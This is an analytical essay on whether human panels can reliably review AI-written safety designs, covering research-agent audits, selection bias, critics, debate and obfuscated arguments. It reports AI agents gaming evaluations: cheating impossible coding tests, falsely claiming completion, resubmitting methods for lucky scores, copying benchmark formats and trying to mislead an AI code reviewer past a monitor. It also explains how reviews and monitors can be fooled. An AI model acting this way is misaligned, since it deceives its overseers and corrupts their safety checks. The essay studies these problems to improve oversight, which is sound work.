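These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 53.7% and 81.5% from the version published in 2026.

The working records make a large practical difference. Suppose 20% of a laboratory's projects have one of these flaws, and the laboratory accepts every project that the auditor does not flag. At the preprint's rates, 19% of the accepted projects would be flawed if the auditor saw only the paper, and 7% if the auditor also saw the records and code.

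Auditors' poor results when given only the papers may be partly due to how Luo and colleagues built the test. Some flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For example, they changed the code and the records to create cases of training on test data. If they left the paper unchanged, no auditor could have found the flaw by reading it. The result still shows that records help, but not how often such flaws occur or how well an expert would do with the paper alone.

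Better record-keeping during the research can also help. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that links each claim to its sources, code and experiments. In their own audit across three research tasks, between 3.6% and 16.7% of the system's accepted claims did not match the evidence. These rates were lower than those of three other systems in every comparison.

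### When a system chooses its own best result

Luo and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of selection. Both AI systems try several versions of an experiment and use an internal score to decide which one to develop or report. Careful machine-learning researchers choose between versions using separate validation data and look at the test data only at the end. Otherwise, the chosen version's test score is likely to be too high.

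The researchers took five versions from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. In the control condition, the version with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. In the other condition, the researchers reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored the test scores would make the same choices in both conditions.

| System | Condition | Chose the version with the best training and validation scores | Chose the version with the worst |
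|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Control | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Test scores reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist | Control | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist | Test scores reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the difference. Anyone who read only the final paper would also miss the bias, since the paper describes the chosen version and may omit the others. The bias did not require either system to have a stake in how people would use the research.

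The experiment does not measure how much damage this does in practice, because versions with excellent validation scores rarely have terrible test scores unless someone swaps them. The optimizer's curse gives a rough estimate of the usual effect, which can be trivial or serious depending on how many examples each score is based on. Suppose five methods are all truly 70% accurate, their errors are independent, and a system reports the highest score on 10,000 test examples. That score will be too high by about half a percentage point on average. With only 200 examples, it would be too high by nearly four points.

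### Two papers that expert reviewers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues studied what happens when reviewers know a subject extremely well. They gave an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 for running the model, plus computing time for experiments. One or two of the original paper's human authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

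They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering, but the authors found the experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. In one paper, the agent tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's data, failed, and concluded that no method of that type would work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems.

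This is partly evidence that expert review works. The agent's papers looked complete and included extensive experiments, but the reviewers still recognised that the conclusions did not follow, and they rated their certainty at 4 and 5 out of 5. The engineers on a laboratory's panel would have a harder job, because these reviewers had spent months on the same question and already had their own answer, whereas a laboratory asks an oracle for a successor because its engineers do not have one.

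The study also provides little evidence about flaws that experts miss. The reviewers approved neither paper, so there was no approved work to check for hidden flaws. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and both had obvious problems, such as exceeding the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues did not include sound papers to test whether the reviewers would accept them.

The agent's response to criticism is more useful evidence. During the six days, it repeatedly sent drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. This resembles a panel returning a specification with objections, which might lead an oracle to hide a weakness instead of repairing it. But Kirgis and colleagues read the code and records and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agent gave up its more marketable claims when experiments contradicted them, and added caveats.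 When one experiment briefly seemed to reverse a negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

Repeated rejection therefore does not always push a system towards hidden flaws. But the agent was not trained on the reviews, and it had only days to respond to them. It also gave too much weight to the most lenient of its outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts. If developers had trained it on that reviewer's verdicts, they might have encouraged papers that satisfy a lenient reader.

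### What a comparison group would add

To find out whether selection makes hidden flaws more common, researchers need to compare selected designs with unselected designs from the same source. Few of these studies do so.

| Evidence | Available comparison | Does it isolate selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital evolution | Earlier generations of the same population | Partly, but only for a few striking cases |
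| CUDA Engineer and AlphaEvolve | No count of exploits in unselected candidates | No |
| METR | Human patches that projects had already accepted, and AI patches that failed the tests | No |
| Beel and colleagues | No second group with a different filter | No |
| Luo and colleagues, choice between versions | The same versions with their original test scores | Yes, for test scores |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A second AI model on one question | No |

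METR's human patches had been through even more selection than the AI patches, because maintainers had already discussed and accepted them. They show how strict the reviewers were, but they are not a control group for testing whether the AI models would have written better code without pressure to pass tests.

Without an unselected group for comparison, the same finding can support opposite conclusions about the panel. Suppose an audit of 99 approved designs finds 66 sound ones and 33 with hidden flaws. If the oracle originally wrote two sound designs for every flawed one, the panel's approval had no effect on the ratio. If it wrote ten sound designs for every flawed one, the panel made the ratio five times worse. If it wrote equal numbers of both, the panel halved the ratio of flawed designs to sound ones.

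Most of the evidence on code and research therefore supports the modest claim that the flaws left after a check are mostly ones the check misses. It gives much less support to the claim that selection increases such flaws. The clearest support for the second claim comes from Ofria's programs, Luo and colleagues' choice experiment, and the experiments on human evaluators, which compared answers from before and after training.

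A laboratory could fill this gap by setting aside a random sample of its oracle's designs before the panel sees any, and later auditing that sample as thoroughly as the approved designs. Its engineers would have to spend time on many designs they would never build, including obviously bad ones. The audit would need stronger methods than the panel's review.

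## Are AI-made safety designs harder to review than human ones?

Human engineers need approval too. Managers fund proposals that convince them, journals publish papers that satisfy referees, and people whose designs pass review tend to get promoted. If approval favours flaws that reviewers miss, it should do so in human work as well. Anyone arguing against relying on an oracle's designs therefore has to identify a risk that the oracle adds.

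Choosing among an oracle's designs can involve much more selection than choosing among human ones. In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that people build an AI system to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He asked what the best of 1,000,000 ideas from a future language model would look like. Choosing the best of a million moves the outcome 12.8 nats from the base distribution, while a review that accepts the best quarter of human proposals moves it only 1.4. A person may also drop many ideas before writing one up, but partly because they doubt the ideas will work, whereas a panel choosing from a million drafts can select only by how much each one impresses it.

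Human engineers who design a successor AI also usually have a motive to avoid flaws that the panel would miss, because they have reputations to protect and will have to live with the result. An oracle may lack this motive. If it is disinterested, it has no reason either to plant such a flaw or to avoid one.

### Work that people cannot supervise well

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI-made safety research will be harder to review than human research. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to make the next one safe. They set aside scheming, in which agents strategically pursue a hidden objective, but the agents they consider may still misbehave in isolated ways, such as cheating on a test.

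In this plan, agents and human researchers study the next agent and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimated risk is low enough, the developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. The estimates must also be calibrated. For example, about one in 100 of the agents given a 1% risk of scheming should turn out to be scheming.

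Some of this work is crisp, meaning that people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem. Other tasks are fuzzy, meaning that they have no clear criteria for success. People may still judge fuzzy tasks well, just as they can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they cannot define a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

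They think two such tasks matter most. The first is measuring what people actually care about. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm to see what it does, so researchers rely on honesty tests, experiments with weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful AI. The second is combining many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

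Scientists have often judged such things badly. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to give it up. Physicists recovered because experiments kept exposing their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this, because developers might deploy a dangerous AI before they find the error in its safety assessment.

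### Five reasons to expect errors that are harder to find

Human research also contains errors that nobody has noticed, so Bowkis and colleagues need reasons why AI research would be worse. They give five.

Optimization pressure may make AI-made safety designs harder to review than human ones. Training on human feedback tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss, so the remaining errors are harder to find but not necessarily more common.

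AI systems also make mistakes that people would not expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which reveals to the model taking it that it is a test. Human researchers are unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not look for it. Models can also recognise authorship from subtle clues in a text, so they might identify a test from wording that no reviewer would think to check. But once someone has noticed the file name, the panel can add it to a checklist, so strange mistakes are most dangerous when nobody has caught one of their kind before.

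A third reason is that AI work is more correlated. Agents with the same weights, training data and training process tend to make the same mistakes. Ten engineers from one university also share some blind spots, but ten copies of a model are far more alike.

The volume of research that agents can produce also makes review harder. A panel with 1,000 hours can spend 100 hours on each of ten papers, but only half an hour on each of 2,000. Bowkis and colleagues expect hurried reviewers to miss more. They also warn that agents may eventually invent the measures of success, so that a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that optimizes it. The laboratory has more control over volume than over the other problems, since it can limit the number of designs it considers to what its panel can read properly.

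Finally, people may be unable to follow the arguments for a design. Making a very capable AI safe might depend on concepts that people lack, or on patterns that an AI has learned from vast amounts of data. The panel could reject every design it does not understand, but it would then lose some sound ones. This reason applies mainly to future systems, whereas the others could already apply to current ones.

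### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even a panel that finds no error in any single piece of evidence can reach the wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, then taken together they suggest that scheming is very unlikely. But they might all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten could be invalid.

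A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the panel initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the successor is scheming, and each paper reports one test. A safe successor always passes. A scheming one passes half the time if the theory is right and always if the theory is wrong, which has a 10% chance. A scheming successor therefore passes any one test 55% of the time, and every paper reports this figure correctly.

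The successor passes all ten tests. The theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, so a scheming successor would pass every test about 10% of the time, and the risk of scheming is now about 2.5%. A panel that treats the tests as independent would raise 0.55 to the tenth power and conclude that the risk is about 0.06%, roughly one-fortieth of the correct figure.

Ten more papers of this kind would reduce the risk only from 2.5% to 2.4%, because the remaining risk comes almost entirely from the theory. A single test that did not depend on the theory would cut the risk to about 1.2% if a scheming successor had a 50% chance of passing it.

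Human researchers also mistake papers that share an assumption for independent evidence, since a whole field can share one. An oracle makes this mistake easier by supplying many papers that differ on the surface. The panel can allow for shared assumptions it has identified, such as two papers' use of the same technique, but it won't know about all of them. Bowkis and colleagues add that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them appear related. Choosing a few key papers would simplify the assessment, but if an agent chooses them, the panel has to trust the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

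### What Bowkis and colleagues did not measure

The calculation shows that correlated evidence can mislead, but not how often it does. Bowkis and colleagues ran no experiments, and nothing they cite directly compares how hard it is to find errors in research done by AI and by humans.

Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models produce misleading work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates are high, but the tasks were extreme and the testers detected the failures. Bowkis and colleagues also say many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present.

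The studies of expert review by METR and by Kirgis and colleagues do not settle the question either. Their reviewers rejected much of the AI work because they noticed its faults, and work can be bad without being hard to review.

### Is checking a design easier than producing one?

People who hope to delegate safety research usually assume that they can recognise good work they could not have produced. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most domains. Football spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build.

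His most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS. He estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet two committees reviewing the same papers made the same accept or reject decision on 77% of them, and agreed 94% of the time about accepting the most highly rated ones.

If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time, so 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Agreement also does not show that the decisions were right, because two committees can overlook the same flaw. The example supports the claim that reviewing takes much less work than writing, but it does not show how many flaws reviewers miss.

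Leike acknowledged several exceptions. Work designed to fool the reviewer may be much harder to judge. For instance, a malicious system could plant a hidden behaviour in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. He also thought that if reviewers cannot safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. A panel that cannot run a successor at full power has a similar problem.

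John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the proposal in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a repost of Leike's earlier essay. He argued that optimizing for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. In his view, people can evaluate work easily in mathematics and physics because those fields have precise formulations of what they study, which alignment research does not yet have.

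Christiano replied that difficulty varies between fields, with alignment somewhere in the middle. People can recognise a precise formulation far more easily than they can invent one. He agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short. But he expected good work to quickly become easier than fooling the reviewer when the review is long and includes well-informed critics, depending on the kind of work.

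Wentworth then used a counting argument to explain why deception would be easier. Among all possible ten-page documents, many would look like good alignment proposals to a reviewer, but far fewer would also be good. Another commenter illustrated this with 2^200 promising proposals, of which 2^100 are correct. A system that picked a promising proposal at random would have a one in 2^100 chance of picking a correct one, and selecting further for appearance would not help.

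Christiano pointed out that the same counting argument applies to human authors, yet people sometimes write good proposals. The argument leaves out how the author chooses what to write. Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own thinking, and can trust the process behind a proposal as well as the proposal itself. People who explain their thinking well can give others some of that trust. Wentworth expected an AI to think so differently from humans that it could fake an understandable line of reasoning more easily than follow one.

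Two identical specifications are equally sound, whoever wrote them, but a panel may have good reason to trust one more if it knows how the author arrived at it. Leike argued that if people cannot evaluate alignment proposals, they will not adopt good human ones either. A commenter replied that people could still back authors with a good record on other problems, although this has its own risks. The commenter added that people might judge ordinary human proposals more reliably than ones a superhuman model wrote to get the highest possible score. Another commenter expected the opposite problem, that people would accept bad proposals because they are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws.

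Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that a powerful AI considers options that people would never think of. The effects of its output depend on a world that people only partly understand, so they cannot tell from the output whether the consequences will be good. He concluded that no plan is both powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe and simple enough for people to check first. He thought people could solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries, but expected that they would have to succeed on the first critical try.

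Yudkowsky's conclusion goes further than his premises support. A panel may not always need to foresee every effect of a design if it can establish that the design has a few important properties. But some of those properties may be hard to check. In a discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth wrote that a single property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they cannot easily verify it. A critic replied that Wentworth was disputing that checking is easy, when the claim was only that checking is easier than producing.

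The critic is right about the difference, but the laboratory needs checking to be easy enough to do reliably, however hard it is to produce a design. A review that takes 1% of the effort of writing a specification is still dangerous if it regularly misses a serious flaw. Leike came close to this position in the 2022 discussion, where he thought it unlikely that unaided people could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, and defended the weaker claim that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

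He also noted that rejecting good proposals does little harm, because more computing power can produce more of them. But a stricter panel makes the accepted proposals safer only if it rejects a larger share of the flawed proposals than of the good ones.

### A proof, a program and a specification

Formal proofs are the best case for Leike and Christiano's view. A proof can take years to find, but once it is written, a computer can check every step. The check doesn't depend on the author's motives or the number of discarded attempts. The panel still has to decide for itself whether the theorem describes what it wanted, a problem that faulty definitions of security also raise in cryptography.

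Programs are a mixed case. Writing a program that stops is trivial, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. A panel does not need such a method, since it can reject any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a simpler one. It can also ask the author to supply statements about what the program does at each stage. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato) explains mathematically why finding correct statements like these is harder than checking given ones. An oracle could therefore find the statements and leave the panel to check them.

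But the statements help only if they cover what the panel cares about. A banking program might be proven never to crash and still send money to the wrong account. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that being able to read and run all the code is not enough either.

Some parts of a specification for a successor AI resemble a proof or a program. The panel can check whether the training code runs, whether the data matches its description, and how a small version performs. But it most needs to know whether the successor will be safe at full power, and it has neither a formal definition of that safety nor a safe way to test for it. Wentworth's objection is strongest here, while Leike and Christiano are probably right about most of the rest. A human team's specification would have the same weakness, so the panel's advantage in reviewing human work comes mainly from what it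 knows about the people who wrote it.

### Research with and without feedback

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He first considers how hard it is to evaluate research by AIs that are not scheming. He is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments, formal methods or both, and less optimistic about conceptual work, where neither gives a clear answer. He therefore suggests first automating the research that is easier to evaluate, then using large amounts of it to help automate the rest safely.

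He is also reassured that the problem is not unique to alignment. If people struggle to evaluate AI work, this will also slow capabilities research and many profitable uses of AI, so developers will have strong reasons to find solutions. One commenter on the essay doubted that the two kinds of research face the same difficulty, because developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure, but for alignment they have only human judgement, which may be faulty. Another commenter noted that code written to cheat its tests does not work and users notice, whereas a bridge may fail years after people approve its design.

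Whether easy research helps with hard research also depends on what it produces. Experiments could yield better tools for inspecting models, which would make some hidden flaws visible. They could also produce many reassuring results that rest on the same assumption, as in the ten-papers example.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows how much AI systems can achieve where good measurements exist. The researchers asked AI agents to invent training methods that reduce ten failures in language models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and revealing private information. This is close to the laboratory's request, because a successor's specification has to include a training method.

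For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate system for scoring. The agents could see and build on each other's results, but they could not use test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

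The score came from three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

share of the gap closed = (score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

and took the geometric mean of these shares. This makes it hard to win by improving on only some of the tests. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

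They then tested the methods in ways that the agents had not optimized:

| Test | Did the results help choose the method? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' benchmarks | Yes | Scores improved for all ten failures |
| A benchmark hidden from the agents | Not for the top-ranked method, but it decided which leading method went on to the tests below | The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten |
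| Conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool | No | Less bad behaviour in almost every comparison |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | No | The improvement persisted |

The agents tried roughly 150 scored methods per failure, and the highest-scoring ones still did better on tests not used to select them. Petri scores also improved as the benchmark scores rose. These results are strong evidence against the idea that selecting AI designs by an imperfect measure usually makes them worse.

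In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Methods that agents optimized against a single benchmark did not improve behaviour more generally. Using several independent measures of a failure seems to make it harder to score well without reducing the failure.

The agents also did better than people in a limited comparison. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea but could not revise the idea after seeing results. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, partly because the agents could learn from their results and partly because the best of about 150 noisy scores will be too high (the optimizer's curse).

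Some of the agents tried to exploit the procedure. A monitor read their written reasoning after each run, and a further check confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved trying to mislead the AI reviewer that approved the code (some attempts fell into more than one category). One agent planned to include data resembling a test for sycophancy and defend it as a "generic pressure pattern".

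None of the attempts to copy formats or mislead the reviewer reached the top three, so the safeguards worked well against the cheating that Chen and colleagues found. The 2.4% excludes any cheating that the monitor missed. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system that pursued reward harder might manipulate scores or report only its best runs.

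Another part of the study resembles the laboratory's situation even more closely. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tried over 50 solutions and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the agent optimized the Petri score directly, so the 65% is not an independent test, unlike the Petri results for the smaller models.

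### Failures that nobody has measured

Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures because they all had established tests. The hidden benchmark and the Petri audits both tested for the same named failure as the visible benchmarks. The experiment therefore shows that improvements can carry over to new tests of a known problem, but not what happened to problems that nobody tested for.

Reducing one failure can worsen another. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together, the researchers rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. A solution that worsened an eleventh failure would have been rejected only if another check happened to detect it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the same danger applies to any quality that a proxy leaves out.

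Chen and colleagues say that their agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of each new generation of AI from what people knew about the previous one. They also suggest turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a reliable test. These proposals could shorten the list of unmeasured failures, but the first requires a pattern that continues from weaker models, and the second requires somebody to have already seen the failure.

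Their results are compatible with the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, whom they cite to explain why they chose measurable problems. Reducing sycophancy on several benchmarks is close to a crisp task, but no agent in the experiment had to do the fuzzy task of deciding whether ten such improvements make a successor safe to build.

Nobody has tested whether reviewers find flaws less often in AI-made designs than in equally flawed human ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a suitable kind of task, which experts can judge reliably but non-experts cannot. Researchers could give non-experts a mixture of human and AI work, hide who wrote it, and use the experts' verdicts to count the errors that the non-experts missed. Repeating this with work the AI produced before and after it was trained on the non-experts' approval would separate the effect of selection from the effect of AI authorship.

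## Can adversarial review find what ordinary review misses?

Leike's more cautious claim was that people with AI help are better at judging proposals than at producing them. Adversarial review is one way to provide that help. The laboratory gives the oracle's specification to a second AI system, the critic, and rewards the critic when the panel agrees that it has found a flaw. The panel then only has to recognise a flaw that the critic has pointed out, which is often much easier than finding it. For example, the reviewers of the calendar program could quickly confirm its error for the year 2100 once someone told them where to look.

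The critic becomes part of the reviewers' procedure, so a good critic turns some hidden flaws into visible ones.

### Early AI critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this idea by paying people to write summaries of stories and articles with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Other people then listed everything wrong with each summary, and some of them also saw up to eight criticisms by a language model. Readers who saw the model's criticisms found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without help. The criticisms they wrote were valid about as often (71%, compared with 73% without help), so they were not accepting whatever the model suggested.

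*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked several criticisms of the altered program. OpenAI then used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write criticisms that contractors would rank highly. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, a criticism that sounded convincing but missed the bug was less likely to rank highly.

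CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than paid contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor who read the criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without criticisms, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it flagged.

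CriticGPT also invented bugs. Longer criticisms caught more real bugs but included more invented ones. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

The programs in these tests were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs that span many lines. They also did not test whether ratings made with a critic's help produce better models. They warn that a critic might remove some human biases but introduce consistent ones of its own, which could make training worse.

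### Planted flaws in research designs

A specification for a successor AI is more like a research plan than a short program. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested how well language models judge such plans. They took experiments from highly rated machine-learning papers and used language models to describe each design and then make a small edit that undermined it. An edit might give one method more tuning than its rival, for instance, or let test data leak into training. The median design is about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2% of the text.

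In the main test, a model sees the original and altered versions of a design and chooses the sounder one, so it does not have to find the flaw in a design shown alone. It scores a point only if it picks the original whichever version is shown first, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on 1,858 pairs. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, partly because its choice often depended on the order.

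The laboratory's panel will not have a sound version of each flawed specification to compare it with. In a test closer to the panel's situation, models saw one design at a time and scored it from 0 to 100. Opus 5 scored the original higher in 68.8% of pairs (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. This is still not a detection rate, because the model never had to decide which scores were low enough to reject a design.

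Critics may do better on ordinary flaws, since Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some of the models found easy. Some of their apparent mistakes are also probably faults in the benchmark. People with graduate-level training checked 210 pairs, one person per pair, and judged 166 valid. The sample contained a large share of pairs that strong models had failed, and after correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). The checkers usually rejected a pair because the edit changed the method without making it clearly worse. A perfect judge that picked the original in half of the invalid pairs would score about 93%.

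The kinds of mistakes the models made may matter more than their scores. Models often noticed the planted flaw but excused it as standard practice or accepted the justification given in the design. They also tended to treat extra detail as a sign of rigour. An oracle trained to satisfy such a critic might learn to write detailed, conventional designs with a plausible excuse for every weakness.

On 896 of the harder pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind of flaw it was. A panel could therefore ask its critics to look for each known kind of flaw in turn. But the critics might then invent more flaws when the specification is sound, and the panel could not ask about kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of.

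### How a short debate could settle a long argument

When a critic raises a single objection, the panel still has to decide whether the critic is right. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the design's author replies to the objection and the critic responds. They continue until they disagree about something simple enough for a person to judge, and that judgement decides the reward.

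Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it:

1. The critic claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the calculation step by step and defends the result.
3. The critic challenges one step, which uses an outside library of code.
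4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the program will run with a different version of the library.

A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the whole change.

Adversarial review could save the panel a lot of work. Suppose the argument that a specification is safe has a million steps, and exactly one is wrong. The author divides the argument in half, the critic points to the half that contains the error, and they repeat this with that half. After 20 rounds one step is left, and the panel checks only that step. Doubling the length of the argument would add only one round.

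The critic must be able to tell which half contains the error. The original mathematical results assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so the critic always could.

Most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in the results, but regard practical training experiments as a central open question. McAleese and colleagues note that earlier tests with people mainly used multiple-choice questions about short stories the judges had not read. A debater in those tests can expose an error by quoting the story. The laboratory's panel has the full text of the specification, but may struggle to work out what it implies.

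### Errors that neither debater can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, in which one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers had changed the rules to stop tricks such as vague claims and evasive answers, but a dishonest debater could still often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

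Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take an impractical amount of computing. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can choose a number X and argue that:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X, other than itself.

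The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which without factoring the number. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the possible factors into smaller ranges, the honest one can only guess each time which range contains a factor. The range that finally reaches the judge will almost certainly contain no factor, so the dishonest debater's claim about it will be true.

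Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why searching for factors is so hard. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, a debater chooses a natural-sounding subclaim that is probably true if the main answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the main answer is wrong. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has many false claims from which to argue for the wrong answer.

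Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Suppose a safety argument has 1,000 steps, one is wrong, and the panel checks 50 at random. The panel will miss the error 95% of the time, and its results will then look the same as if the argument were sound. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would reveal a flaw. This requires the argument to be fairly short, or to remain valid unless many steps are wrong.

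In an obfuscated argument, the flaw's location is hidden from both the oracle and the panel. A disinterested oracle could still learn to produce such arguments if training rewards it for winning debates, because its critic would often fail to refute them.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve this problem by changing who has to locate a mistake. In prover-estimator debate, the prover makes an argument and breaks its main claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further.

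At each stage, the rules compare the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. The prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of a discrepancy, and it gains more when the discrepancy is larger. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the implied probability.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gains little. The estimator can still reject the main claim, because its estimates allow for one false subclaim.

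Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- **An honest prover can win** against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable.
- **A dishonest prover gains little on average** against a suitable estimator, even if its argument is unstable or obfuscated. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but only by a limited factor.

An argument is ρ-stable if the following holds: when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires ten claims to be true, ρ is 10. If d is the number of levels in the argument, the guarantees are

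honest prover's average reward ≥ 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1)

any prover's average reward ≤ (share of correct answers) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small error that the estimator can reduce by using more computing power.

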